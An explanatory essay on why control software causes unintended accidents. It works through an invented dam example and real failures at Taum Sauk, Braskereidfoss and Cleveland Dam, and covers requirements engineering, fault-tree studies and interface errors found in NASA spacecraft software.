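# Why the behaviour of complex software cannot be fully predicted, and why designers miss the interactions that cause accidents

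## The parts of a control program, shown on an invented dam

A control program is software that reads sensors and commands physical equipment such as gates, pumps or brakes. Control programs brake trains, dose chemicals and help fly aircraft. Digital instruments and controls are also increasingly common at dams, according to *Digital Information Management and Controls*, a guidance page from the Association of State Dam Safety Officials in the United States. Staff can use them to read water levels and move gates remotely.

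A control program can cause serious harm that nobody intended, sometimes without any part of it breaking. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one method of finding such dangers in a design, describes a car-rental company in coastal Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device. The device disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Customers drove the cars onto ferries and switched off the engines. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the cars, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to drag them ashore. The devices, cars and ferries had all worked, but the designers had apparently overlooked the ferry, which was part of the device's operating environment. A program's operating environment is everything outside it that affects it or that it affects, including water, equipment, people and other programs.

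### The control loop

At a dam, a sensor turns the height of the water into a number. The program compares that number with a target level and works out how far the gates should open. It sends a command to the gate motor, which moves the gates and changes how much water leaves the reservoir. The level then rises or falls, the sensor reports the new height, and the cycle repeats. Leveson and Thomas describe every such loop using the same four parts: a controller (here the program), the control actions it sends, the process it controls (here the water), and the feedback that comes back.

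The program gets information about the water only from the sensor. It represents the reservoir with a few stored numbers, which Leveson and Thomas call a process model, and computes its commands from them. If driftwood jams the sensor, the numbers will no longer match the reservoir, and the program will send the wrong command even if every line of its code is correct. Designers therefore often install two sensors and compare their readings. Barnbaum and Bell describe three Tasmanian dams where engineers fully automated the gates using industrial computers. If one level sensor there shows an impossibly fast rise and its duplicate does not, the computer raises an alarm.

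An operator usually watches the loop and can override it. Leveson and Thomas treat the operator as a second controller above the program, whose understanding of the reservoir can be just as wrong, especially if the control room screen shows the same sensor's reading. A paper from the Bureau of Reclamation, the US agency that runs many dams in the western states, advised against automatic control at the gate wherever most of the operation depends on the operator's judgement. It recommended manual releases with remote monitoring instead. The operator also has to be able to reach the equipment. At Alamo Dam in Arizona, according to the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Water Control Plan*, hydrogen sulphide can build up to lethal levels in the gate chamber, and one valve can be operated only from inside it.

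The state of a program is the set of values that, together with the next inputs, determine what it does next. For a gate program, these might be the last water level it accepted, the current gate openings, the outflow an hour ago and the reading of an internal timer. The same sensor reading can lead to different commands on different days because the state differs, so predicting the next command requires knowing the history as well as the reading. When the level is ten centimetres above target, for example, the program may open a gate if the timer has run out but do nothing if the timer has just started.

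### An invented dam and its water balance

This dam is invented, and its numbers are round so that a reader can check them by hand. The reservoir covers 2 square kilometres, or 2 million square metres. Water can leave only through three gates, which each pass up to 200 cubic metres a second, for a total of 600. On an ordinary day the water stands 1.5 metres below the top of the dam.

Two steps give the level at any moment. Water is neither made nor lost, so inflow minus outflow equals the rate at which the stored volume changes; TxDOT's *Reservoir Versus Channel Routing*, from the Texas Department of Transportation, gives this as the basic equation of the subject. The change in stored volume, as Fenton (1989), in *A simplified approach to reservoir routing*, puts it, is the area of the water surface multiplied by the change in its height. Together:

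change of level = (inflow − outflow) × time / area

Suppose 450 cubic metres a second flow in and 50 flow out. In one hour the reservoir gains 400 × 3,600 = 1.44 million cubic metres, which raises its surface of 2 million square metres by 0.72 metres. If the gates never moved, the water would reach the top in about two hours and five minutes. In a real reservoir, the surface widens as the water rises and the flow through a gate depends on the depth of water behind it, but the invented dam has neither effect.

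Two hours gives an operator time to notice and act. If the reservoir covered only a tenth of the area, the same flood would use up the 1.5 metres in twelve and a half minutes. Engineers call two parts tightly coupled when the connection between them is so fast or rigid that a disturbance in one reaches the other before anyone can step in. Coupling depends on the whole arrangement of water, gates and people, so the same program would be loosely coupled to the large reservoir but tightly coupled to the small one.

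### Requirements, specifications, faults, failures and hazards

A requirement states what must be true in the world outside the program. The invented dam has two requirements. The water must never pass over the dam, and the river below must never rise faster than people standing in it can get out. A specification states what the program must do with its inputs and outputs, for instance "open the gates when the accepted level is above target". Designers write the specification hoping that the requirements will hold if the program meets it.

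One requirement can lead to very different specifications. On the San Joaquin River in California, where a sudden rise in 2018 swept several teenagers into the water and one person drowned, the utility PG&E proposed keeping a steady flow of about 500 cubic feet a second below its dam, so that people would see the water moving and stay out. American Whitewater, which represents paddlers and is a party to the dispute, objects in *Public Safety and the San Joaquin River Gorge (CA)* (2026) that moving water attracts swimmers on a hot day and that a steady flow does nothing to prevent a later surge. It wants a rule limiting the river's rise or fall to one foot an hour. A program could maintain PG&E's steady flow perfectly and people could still drown.

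A fault is a defect in a part or in the design, such as a cracked gear in the gate motor or a wrong number in the program. A failure is an event in which a part stops doing what its specification demands, such as the gear breaking and the gate staying shut. Faults can exist for years without a failure. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call a fault dormant until it produces a wrong value somewhere in the system. They also use "failure" more broadly, for any departure from what the system is for. A program that follows a bad specification has then failed too, and the fault is in the specification. The narrower sense is more convenient for a dam because it separates problems that need different remedies. A spare motor helps when a gear breaks, but not when a program follows bad instructions.

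A hazard is a condition of the whole system that can lead to harm. Leveson and Thomas add that the harm follows in the worst surrounding conditions, so a hazard can exist without hurting anyone. A gate that opens suddenly is a hazard even when the riverbed below is empty, because the designers control the gate but not whether people are downstream. Dam staff sometimes check for people themselves. At Alamo Dam, the dam tender makes sure nobody is in the channel below before the monthly test of the gates.

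### Two safe choices that together send water over the dam

One team at the invented dam is responsible for the anglers who fish below it. The team lets the outflow rise by at most 100 cubic metres a second per hour. Real dams have similar rules. *Project Data* (2020), an appendix to the water management plan for the federal dams of the Columbia River system, gives a normal limit for Albeni Falls Dam of 5,000 cubic feet a second in any hour, about 142 cubic metres a second.

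The team checks its choice against a flood in which the inflow jumps from 50 to 450 cubic metres a second and stays there. The outflow starts at 50 and takes four hours to catch up. The gap between the two shrinks evenly from 400 to zero over that time, so it averages 200. The reservoir gains 200 × 14,400 seconds = 2.88 million cubic metres. This raises the water by 1.44 metres, and the dam holds with six centimetres to spare.

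A second team is responsible for the sensor. Wind raises waves on the reservoir, and a gate that moves with every wave wears out its motor and sends pulses of water down the river. The team therefore makes the program wait 10 minutes before it accepts a new level. In the same flood, this makes the gap of 400 cubic metres a second last 600 seconds longer, which adds 240,000 cubic metres of water and raises the reservoir by 0.12 metres. If the gates could then open freely, the outflow would match the inflow within minutes and the reservoir would stay well over a metre below the top, so this choice is also safe.

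With both choices in the program, the flood arrives, ten minutes pass, and only then do the gates begin their slow opening.

| Hours since the gates began to open | Outflow (cubic metres a second) | Rise with the limit alone (metres) | Rise with the limit and the wait (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 150 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 250 | 1.08 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 350 | 1.35 | 1.47 |
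| 4 | 450 | 1.44 | 1.56 |

The water passes the top of the dam about three hours and twenty minutes after the flood begins, when the gates are letting out about 370 cubic metres a second, although they could pass 600. (The true peak would be slightly below 1.56 metres, because the formula ignores water spilling over the dam.) The first requirement no longer holds, even though the sensor has reported the right level throughout, the motors have obeyed every command, and the program has met both teams' specifications.

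This is an interaction, an effect that two or more parts produce together and that does not appear when each is examined alone. Here 1.44 and 0.12 add up to 1.56 metres, which exceeds 1.5, but each team compared only its own number with the whole 1.5 metres. *Hazard Analysis with STPA Methods*, a study of steel casting, warns of a similar interaction, in which a slight lag in a motor or valve and a slight drift in a sensor may each be insignificant but together produce an unsafe command.

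Small changes to the numbers can hide the problem. The dam would hold if the limit were 105 instead of 100, with a peak of 1.49 metres, or if the inflow jumped to 440 instead of 450, with about a centimetre to spare. The rise from the limit grows with the square of the jump in inflow, because a larger jump means both a larger gap and a longer time to close it, while the rise from the wait grows only in proportion to the jump. A jump half as large, from 50 to 250, would raise the water by 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42 metres, and an engineer who saw that result would have little reason to worry.

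The operator would have had time to step in, but would have seen little cause for alarm on the screen. The gates were opening as designed, and the water was rising more slowly every hour. Someone would have had to calculate how much further the water would rise to see that it would end up six centimetres too high.

Alamo Dam's *Water Control Plan* also limits how fast releases may increase, but it has an exception that the invented dam lacks. Once the lake passes a set height, the staff open all three outlet gates to their maximum, and from then on they release water strictly for the safety of the dam. If the invented dam had a similar rule that lifted the limit once the accepted level had risen one metre, the water would stop rising about 0.4 metres below the top. But the rule would also suddenly send roughly 380 more cubic metres a second down the river, towards the anglers the limit was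 meant to protect. Somebody has to decide which requirement takes priority, and neither team had the authority or the information to do so alone.

### Accident and attack

Avižienis and colleagues separate malicious faults, which somebody introduces to do harm, from nonmalicious ones. An attack in which an intruder breaks into the dam's network and opens the gates is malicious. The limit and the wait are accidental in the ordinary sense, though both teams chose them on purpose. Avižienis and colleagues class such faults as deliberate but nonmalicious. These faults usually come from trade-offs, and people often recognise them as faults only after the system has misbehaved.

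Accidental and deliberate harm overlap in practice, because an intruder normally needs a weakness that an honest designer left behind. They still call for different reasoning, because an attacker, unlike a flood, can choose a day when the sensor is out of order. Records of past floods therefore help to predict the next flood but are much less useful for predicting the next attack. The concern here is accidental harm.

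### The question to decide

Avižienis and colleagues define a dependable system as one whose service "can justifiably be trusted", and they stress the need for justification. For the dam, the question is what would justify putting such a program in charge of the gates.

Someone who has to answer that question can begin with what investigators learned from accidents at real dams. They then need to state what must be true in the world and what the program must do about it, and to understand why competent teams leave things out. Next, they search the design for combinations like the limit and the wait. Tests show how the program behaves in the cases somebody thought to try, and mathematical proof can cover untried cases if its assumptions hold. These steps will miss some behaviour, so the decision also depends on what limits the harm when that behaviour occurs, and on how people run and change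 the program over the years. The same steps apply to a program containing a part trained on data, which has no programmer-written rules to inspect, but several of them become harder.

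## Learning from three dam accidents

Accident investigators usually work backwards from the harm to the condition that allowed it, and then to whatever caused that condition. Someone deciding about the next dam should also read the report forwards from the early decisions, because the next designers will be making decisions at that stage, when nothing looks dangerous yet. For each decision, it helps to write down what people wanted from it and what they assumed about other parts of the dam. At the invented dam, the team that limited the gates' speed assumed the gates would start to open at once, but the other team's wait made that assumption false. In real accidents, the decisions may be made years apart by different companies.

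### Taum Sauk, Missouri, 14 December 2005

The Taum Sauk plant stores energy by pumping water into a mountaintop reservoir when electricity is cheap and letting it run back down through turbines when electricity is expensive. No river feeds the reservoir, so only rain or the pumps can overfill it. It had no spillway, the channel that lets surplus water escape safely from most dams. The owner, AmerenUE, relied on instruments to stop the pumps in time.

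Two reports reconstruct how the pumps overfilled the reservoir, and they agree on the main chain of events. Siemens wrote the *Taum Sauk Project Report* (2006), which covers the controls, for lawyers representing AmerenUE. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul wrote *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (2006) as an independent panel reporting to the federal energy regulator, and it covers both the controls and the dam itself.

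The chain of events began with a repair. The reservoir had leaked since 1963, and in autumn 2004 AmerenUE covered its inner face with a plastic liner, which cut the leakage by about 90%. Hendron and colleagues think the liner probably made the dam more stable than it had ever been. But AmerenUE also replaced the water-level instruments at the same time. The old ones had been fixed to the concrete face. Bolts for the new ones would have pierced the liner, so the designers put the instruments in plastic pipes and tied the pipes to two steel cables, which were secured only at the top and bottom of the slope. In October 2004, the firm installing the liner warned that the planned anchoring was inadequate. The designers redrew it, but the new version did not fit, so AmerenUE altered it on site with their approval.

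The level sensors hung on cables inside one of these pipes and measured the pressure of the water above them. If a sensor stays at a fixed height, more pressure means a fuller reservoir. But the plastic pipe was lighter than water, and it bowed outwards when the ties gave way. The cables inside now followed a curve, and because their length was fixed, their lower ends rose. The sensors then had less water above them and gave readings lower than the real level.

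Installing the new instruments also removed a safety margin that nobody had planned. The dam had sunk by one to two feet since 1963, and the old gauge had sunk about a foot with it. When that gauge read 1,596 feet above sea level, the normal full mark, AmerenUE believes the water was actually at 1,595. The new instruments gave true heights, but the full mark stayed at 1,596, so the operators now filled the reservoir a foot higher than before. The lowest point of the wall around the top was at 1,596.99 feet.

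#### The backup probes

An interlock, a separate device or rule that blocks a dangerous action even if the main program commands it, backed up the level sensors. Two metal probes hung near the top of the wall, and water touching a probe completed an electric circuit. At first, a signal from either probe stopped the pumps. On 30 November 2004 the lower probe stopped a pump while the display showed 1,595 feet, a foot below full. The next day a consulting engineer changed the program to ignore any probe signal shorter than a minute, and he wrote in an email that he was also there to raise the probes.

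By February 2005 the program stopped a pump only if both upper probes were wet. The engineer said he made this change for consistency with the probes that guard against emptying the reservoir, which he had changed in the same way. AmerenUE believes the aim there was to prevent false alarms. The upper probes ended up higher than any height he had recorded, and Hendron and colleagues found no document or witness to explain when or why this happened.

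Siemens worked out from the program code how the controllers, a network of small industrial computers, combined these signals on the day of the accident:

- The main program took two of the three level sensors, subtracted a fixed correction from each, averaged the results and added 0.4 feet. If the figure passed a level chosen by the operators for two seconds, the program stopped a pump.
- Another rule, which operators could not change, stopped the pumps at 1,596.5 feet. It used the same averaged figure, so it depended on the same two sensors.
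- One controller on the mountain read the lower probe and passed on its signal after 60 seconds. A controller in the power house did the same for the upper probe. The first pump's controller stopped that pump if both signals arrived.
- The second pump's controller never received the probe signals, apparently because of a spelling error in its program.

Only the probes could have caught an error in the level sensors, and their protection depended on their height.

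| | Feet above sea level | Relative to the lowest point of the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed level that stopped the last pump, from October 2005 | 1,594.0 | 91 cm below |
| Lower probe, as designed | 1,596.0 | 30 cm below |
| Upper probe, as designed | 1,596.2 | 24 cm below |
| Displayed level in the rule that operators could not change | 1,596.5 | 15 cm below |
| Lowest point of the wall | 1,596.99 | 0 |
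| Lower probe, as found | 1,597.3 to 1,597.4 | 9 to 12 cm above |
| Upper probe, as found | 1,597.7 | 22 cm above |
| Top of the wall beside the probes | 1,598.0 | 31 cm above |

The wall beside the probes was a foot higher than at its lowest point, so water would run over the low stretch before it touched either probe. The probes themselves worked. The alarm went off when contractors lowered them into the water in February 2005, and the probes worked again when Siemens and AmerenUE tested them after the accident. Those tests showed that a wet probe gives a signal, but did not check whether a probe would get wet before the reservoir spilled. In the terms used for the invented dam, the height of the probes was a fault that lay dormant until the level sensors went wrong, and nothing on the operators' screens would have revealed it.

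#### The warnings of autumn 2005

On 25 September 2005, workers saw water pouring over the wall and attributed it to wind from a passing storm. Two days later, when there were no waves, the plant superintendent climbed onto a vehicle and found the water four inches below the top of the wall, although the display showed a level of 1,596 feet. The staff stopped using one sensor, whose reading differed from the other two by a foot, and added a correction of 0.4 feet.

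An internal email of 7 October then came close to finding the fault in the probes. Its writer noted that the lower probe hung seven inches below the top of the wall, so water four inches below the top should have reached it. Both the writer and the superintendent had measured correctly from the top of the wall, but the top was not level, and the superintendent had looked at a different stretch. If he was at the lowest point, as Hendron and colleagues suppose in their report's chronology, the water stood at about 1,596.66 feet, some nine inches below the lower probe.

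By then the staff had also seen the pipes bowing outwards by at least five feet, and they understood that this made the display read low. They lowered the level at which the last pump shut off from 1,596 to 1,594 feet, "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls", in the words of one email. They consulted a diver about a repair and had all the materials by late November, but had trouble scheduling the work.

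Lowering the stop left three feet between the displayed level and the lowest point of the wall. That would have been enough if the display's error had been small and steady, but it varied. A pressure gauge at the power house gives a second estimate of the reservoir's level whenever no water is flowing, and Siemens compared the display with it. On the afternoon of 12 December the display was 1.4 feet below the gauge. The next morning it was 4.3 feet below, and by that evening 1.1 feet.

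Hendron and colleagues think the current from the pumps moved the pipes, especially when both pumps ran, and that the pipes tended to straighten when the plant was generating. The pumps the program controlled were therefore moving the sensors it relied on. On the last night both pumps ran for about twelve minutes, which should have raised the water by about two feet, but the displayed level did not rise at all.

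#### The breach

At 4:42 in the morning the program stopped one pump. At 5:15 an operator at another plant, who had no view of the reservoir, stopped the other pump at the power dispatcher's request. The display read 1,593.7 feet. Siemens estimates that the true level was at least 3.65 feet higher and that water began to run over the wall about ten minutes before the second pump stopped. If the operator had waited for the automatic stop at 1,594 feet, more water would have gone over.

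The dam was a ring of rock topped by a ten-foot wall, and water falling over the wall dug away the rock behind it. The water opened a gap 720 feet (about 220 metres) wide at the top and 430 feet wide at the base. All 4,350 acre-feet of water (5.4 million cubic metres) drained in about 25 minutes, an average of some 3,600 cubic metres a second. It crossed a state park and a campground before reaching the lower reservoir.

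Hendron and colleagues call the missing spillway a very important root cause, because a spillway able to carry the flow of both pumps would have prevented the failure. They also describe Cabin Creek in Colorado, a mountaintop reservoir from the same period that had no spillway either. Its pumps also once sent water over the top, but the dam held, probably because its builders had used cleaner, compacted rock and a gentler slope. Because a list of dam failures would leave out Cabin Creek, readers can learn from such lists how control errors can lead to disaster, but little about how often they do.

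### Braskereidfoss, Norway, 9 August 2023

At Braskereidfoss, a power station on the river Glomma, water flowed over the dam while the three floodgates stood only 15 to 20 per cent open. The dam's owner, Hafslund Eco Vannkraft, hired the consultancy DNV to investigate. DNV's inquiry, included in the company's *Investigation of adverse event at Braskereidfoss Dam, Våler Municipality* (2023), concluded that no technical fault or failure had kept the floodgates from opening. Early press reports had spoken of a failed automatic system, but operators at a centre in Lillehammer normally opened the floodgates by remote command, and no automatic emergency regulator existed to open them if the operators did not. Only a smaller gate at the bottom of the dam adjusted automatically.

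The gates were large enough for the flood. With the reservoir at its normal upper limit, they could together pass about 2,600 cubic metres a second, and at six that morning a gauge at Elverum measured about 1,900 in the river. The dam had withstood a flood of about 3,300 in 1995.

The arrangement worked for most of the previous evening. The operators opened the floodgates a little at a time as Storm Hans swelled the river, and the bottom gate made the fine adjustments. Around midnight staff visited the dam, phoned the operations centre to check the situation, and moved on to other sites. They left the bottom gate on automatic. It soon opened fully as the water rose, and could not open further to offset any additional rise. Nobody moved the floodgates after about 23:45.

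The company had left the dam without staff overnight because it counted on the operations centre to watch the level and call people out. Its instructions required staff on site once the river reached 1,800 cubic metres a second. The river was carrying 1,617 at Elverum at midnight and passed 1,800 before 6 a.m. The storm was raising the rivers almost twice as fast as a typical spring flood, so a threshold that normally gives plenty of notice gave much less.

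Meanwhile the operators were handling critical situations elsewhere. Several alarms from Braskereidfoss reached the centre during the night, but the operators did not notice them because so many others were arriving. DNV also points to fatigue, poorly defined high-water alarms and screens that gave a poor overview.

An older arrangement might have helped. Until 2004 or 2005, alarms from the dam also went to a duty officer at home, first by pager and later by text message. The company ended this when it began to staff the operations centre around the clock. When one dam is in trouble, operators already awake at their desks are a reasonable replacement for an officer asleep at home. But in a regional storm, many dams send alarms to the operations centre at once, and the operators have to watch them all, which the duty officer did not have to do.

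#### How the water disabled the backups

At about 5:20 the level reading stopped rising at 164.76 metres above sea level, 24 centimetres below the top of the dam. The river was still rising, but water had overflowed the tank in which the instrument measured it, so the instrument could no longer track the level as it approached the top.

When the reservoir rose above 165 metres, water could pass through a gap of about 30 centimetres between the dam and the road bridge and run into the power station. The flooding stopped both generating units, whose turbines could carry up to 450 cubic metres a second past the dam, so the river also lost that outlet. Water entered the gatehouses, partly through the pipes used to measure the water level, and disabled the gate motors. The emergency generator, four metres below the top of the dam, also flooded. Around six o'clock, false signals from flooded equipment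 made the control system show all the gates closing.

Staff reached the dam at about 6:45 and tried to open the gates on site, but could not. At 16:30 the earth embankment beside the power station gave way and the water level fell, but nobody was hurt.

For more than five hours, the operators could have opened the gates with a single command, so the coupling was loose for most of the night. It became tight once the water rose above 165 metres, because the same water that made the gates necessary also disabled the motors and the emergency power. A list of the dam's equipment would have included a remote control, a local control and an emergency generator, but all three depended on the floodgates keeping the water below the top of the dam.

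A 1992 safety analysis had described this. It found that once water passed over the pillars between the floodgates, raising the gates would very probably be impossible because the water would destroy the motors. In its covering letter, the company tells the regulator that the measures from 1992 "have essentially been followed up", and stresses that the operations centre is staffed round the clock. But according to DNV, the company had made only some of the changes. It had not fitted emergency lifting gear, raised the measuring pipe, improved the drainage of the gatehouses or sealed the gap by the bridge. DNV thinks these omissions did not cause the gates to stay as they were, but it cannot rule out that making these changes would have limited the damage. The company never identified that night's scenario in its later risk analyses.

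### Cleveland Dam, British Columbia, 1 October 2020

At Cleveland Dam, on the Capilano River just north of Vancouver, a gate that releases water when lowered came down during maintenance work when it should not have. The flow in the river below rose from about 50 to 325 cubic metres a second, and two men died. Under the limit that protects the anglers at the invented dam, a rise of that size would have taken two and three-quarter hours.

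Metro Vancouver, the regional authority that owns Cleveland Dam, blamed human error in programming the control system and dismissed three workers. An automated control had replaced an older mechanical one at the dam. The dam had also released water unexpectedly in 2001 and 2002, although accounts differ on the details.

Metro Vancouver's explanation does not identify the programming error. Someone may have typed a wrong number, or written an instruction that was right for normal operation but wrong during maintenance. Or the program may have started from an unexpected state, such as a stored gate position that no longer matched the gate's actual position. A check on typed values would catch the first mistake but not the other two, so owners of other dams can learn very little from the phrase "human error in programming" about which safeguards they need.

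Cleveland Dam and Braskereidfoss also show that floodgates on a river have no position that is safe in every case. A program that opened the gates whenever the right action was unclear would have helped at Braskereidfoss, but could drown people below a dam like Cleveland. Keeping the gates still would be safer for those people, but would not have helped at Braskereidfoss.

Taum Sauk did have a safe action, because stopping the pumps endangered nobody. Yet the delay, the rule that both probes must be wet, and the probes' higher position all made the pumps less likely to stop. People notice an unnecessary stop the same day and want to prevent another, but they may not notice that the pumps have failed to stop until the reservoir overflows.

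### Whether "human error" explains these accidents

"Human error" can mean that somebody made a mistake, or that the mistake explains the accident. Somebody has almost always made a mistake, because people design, install and run everything at a dam. Investigators and owners disagree about whether the mistake explains the accident.

Siemens found no evidence of operator error at Taum Sauk. The operator who stopped the last pump had only the control system's figures to go by, and any other operator would probably have done the same with them. Siemens was working for AmerenUE's side, but its finding did little to protect the company, because it left the blame with instruments the company had installed. Hendron and colleagues do identify an error, the height of the probes, and they criticise people who made key design decisions without knowing the wall's lowest height to within a foot.

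A defender of personal responsibility could also fairly criticise AmerenUE's staff, who kept pumping for almost ten more weeks even though they knew that water had gone over the wall, that the pipes had come loose and that the display read low. They could have lowered the stopping level further, or sent someone to look at the water after every filling. This criticism is more useful than blaming the operator, because it identifies decisions that another owner could make differently.

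The label fits Braskereidfoss best, since the operators missed alarms and a timely command would probably have saved the dam. DNV calls their lack of awareness the immediate cause, but it rejects the term human error as "not relevant" and treats the missed action as a consequence of weaknesses in the whole system. That verdict partly follows from DNV's method, which assumes that people will make mistakes and that safety-critical systems must cope with them, so the inquiry was unlikely to blame the operators. The published version blacks out the normal number of operators and most of the passage on their fatigue, so outsiders cannot easily judge how overloaded they were.

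Neither objection undermines DNV's main finding that opening the floodgates depended on one action by an operator, with no backup if the operator did not take it. That would have been true even if the operators had been rested and had caught every alarm.

Unlike the programming error at Cleveland Dam, the one at Taum Sauk played no part in the accident. It was a spelling error that entered the program in September 2005 and cut the second pump off from both probes. It stayed in place for three months but did no harm, because the main program stopped that pump in the ordinary way. Programming errors are common, and the harm they do depends on what else lies between the program and the people it could hurt. If one such error at Cleveland Dam could send an extra 275 cubic metres a second down a river with people in it, a full explanation also has to cover why nothing blocked the gate and why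 people were in the river's path during maintenance, neither of which is addressed by dismissing the workers.

Employers and courts need to know whether somebody failed in a duty. Whoever decides on the next control program needs to know what would have prevented the accident even if the same people had made the same mistakes. These questions can have different answers for the same accident. At Taum Sauk, Siemens found no mark near the probes to show the height of the wall's lowest point. A painted line there would have shown that height to whoever raised the probes.

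## Stating what the program must do, and why designers miss interactions

The backup probes at Taum Sauk could work only if the water reached them before it spilled. Every control program depends on assumptions of this kind, because the program can only read inputs and send outputs, and the assumptions connect these to the water and people that the requirement is about.

### From specification to requirement

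The software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out this connection in a series of papers in the 1990s. Zave writes that the environment is not merely the most important thing for requirements but "the only thing". Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) treats a specification as a restricted form of requirement that programmers can implement without knowing anything more about the operating environment. The restriction is useful because the person who codes the gate commands does not need to understand floods. But the person who writes the specification does need to understand them, and the programmers are unlikely to catch a mistake about floods.

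The parts fit together like this:

specification + assumptions about the world ⇒ requirement

A requirement describes how people want the world to be, while an assumption describes how the world is, whatever the program does. If the program meets its specification and the assumptions are true, the requirement must hold. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach this to students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

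At the invented dam, the specification contains the ten-minute wait and the limit of 100 cubic metres a second per hour, and the requirement is that the water never passes over the dam. Several assumptions have to be true for one to follow from the other:

| Assumption | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The sensor reading matches the height of the water. | The pipe around the sensor comes loose, as at Taum Sauk. |
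| The gates move when the program commands them. | Water floods the gate motors, as at Braskereidfoss. |
| The water stands at least 1.5 metres below the top when a flood begins. | Last week's flood left the reservoir high. |
| The inflow never exceeds the outflow by more than a certain amount. | A bigger storm arrives, or a dam upstream opens its gates. |

The last assumption needs a number, which neither team worked out. Call the gap between inflow and outflow at the start of the flood J. The outflow takes J/100 hours to catch up, and the gap averages J/2 over that time, so the reservoir gains 18 × J² cubic metres. The ten-minute wait adds 600 × J. The reservoir has room for 3 million cubic metres below the top of the dam, so the requirement holds only if

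18 × J² + 600 × J ≤ 3,000,000

This allows a gap of up to 391 cubic metres a second. Without the wait, the limit would be 408. The flood in the teams' calculations has a gap of 400, which is between the two limits.

Each team had a sound argument of the kind Jackson and Zave describe, but each argument relied on an assumption that the other team's choice made false.

The dam's other requirement, that the river never rises faster than people can get out of it, depends on more than the level sensor can detect. An increase in flow of 100 cubic metres a second per hour is slow enough only if people notice the water coming and can still reach the bank, and someone asleep on a gravel bar may do neither.

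Nobody can write down every assumption, since the list would have to include even the law of gravity, but a designer can record those that might become false during the dam's life and would break a requirement if they did. De Florio (2016), in *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance*, argues that good programming practice makes this harder. Programmers manage complexity by hiding the inside of each part from the people who use it, and they often hide the part's assumptions as well. He proposes software that stores its assumptions and checks them against actual conditions while it runs. If someone had thought to include the assumption "the level rises while the pumps run", such a program could have raised an alarm at Taum Sauk on the last night, when the displayed level did not change.

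People who know rivers and gates are more likely to think of such a requirement than people who know only software. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a mapping study of earlier research, concludes that checking whether requirements are complete depends heavily on domain knowledge. A language model trained on engineering documents might supply some of it. Deleting requirements from a finished document and counting how many the model restores would test it only on requirements that somebody had already thought of, and the dangerous ones may be those that nobody has.

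Lutz and Mikulski (2004), who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, report in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers keep discovering requirements for complex systems such as spacecraft after putting them into use.

### What a list leaves out

Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways something can go wrong under headings. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) examines how a tree's layout affects people's judgement of it. A later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), describes the part of that study about missing branches.

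They drew a tree of the reasons a car might fail to start. It had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh branch covered all other problems. One group of students saw the full tree, and two other groups saw trees with three of the six main branches missing. Each student estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. The instructions included a warning that the named branches probably did not cover everything.

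A student who noticed what was missing should have added its share to "all other problems". The researchers worked out the correct share from the answers of people who had seen the full tree. They later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Who saw which tree | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
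| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students, without starting, ignition and mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics, without starting, ignition and mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students mostly spread the missing branches' share over the branches they could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43% when the starting, ignition and mischief branches were removed. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. A hazard list with gaps may therefore make the dam look safer than a full list would.

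On the same shortened tree, the mechanics' answers moved about 41% of the way to the correct share and the students' only 16%, so Slovic and colleagues seem a little harsh in calling the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. Experience may have helped, though 16 mechanics are too few to show how much. Some of the effect may also come from the wording rather than a failure of attention, since a person who sees "battery" but no "starting system" may reasonably count a bad starter cable under the battery. But the wording can hardly explain why people forgot about mischief or an empty fuel tank.

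The experiment tested how people judge a list that someone else has written, which is closer to reviewing a design than to creating one. Reviewers often receive a table of hazards and check whether each entry is right, but nothing in the table prompts them to ask which hazards are missing.

Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found a similar problem with floods in 1962. People on flood plains tended to treat recent floods as an upper limit on the losses they needed to worry about. At the invented dam, someone who had never seen the inflow jump by more than 250 cubic metres a second might not ask what happens at 391.

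Experts can also be too sure of the answers they do give. In a test that Slovic and colleagues describe, seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each also gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the ranges contained it. If the ranges had been as good as the engineers believed, and their errors independent, all seven would miss about once in 128 tries. The engineers may well have shared an error because they were judging the same embankment, but a review panel at a dam may share errors in the same way.

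### Combinations that belong to no team

Large projects divide the work by component, because nobody can design a whole dam or spacecraft alone. Each team then checks its own component, as the two teams did in the hypothetical dam example.

The best-known evidence comes from two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied software errors found when engineers combined the parts and tested the whole system. She classed 87 errors in Voyager's software and 122 in Galileo's as safety-related because they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. She traced each one from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, then to the weakness in the project that had made the mistake likely.

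Functions that were present but did the wrong thing made up the largest group, with 52% of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47% on Galileo. In other cases the program lacked an operation it needed, often a check on whether incoming data was reasonable. Some errors were wrong values in a condition or limit, and 73% of these were safety-related. The ten minutes and the 100 cubic metres a second at the invented dam are values of this type. The remaining errors were interface faults, in which the software interacted wrongly with another part of the system.

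The interface faults support the idea that dangerous misunderstandings arise between teams. They came overwhelmingly from poor communication between a development team and other groups, often between programmers and systems engineers, and rarely from poor communication within a team. The programmers lacked documents describing how the hardware behaved, so they made wrong assumptions about it.

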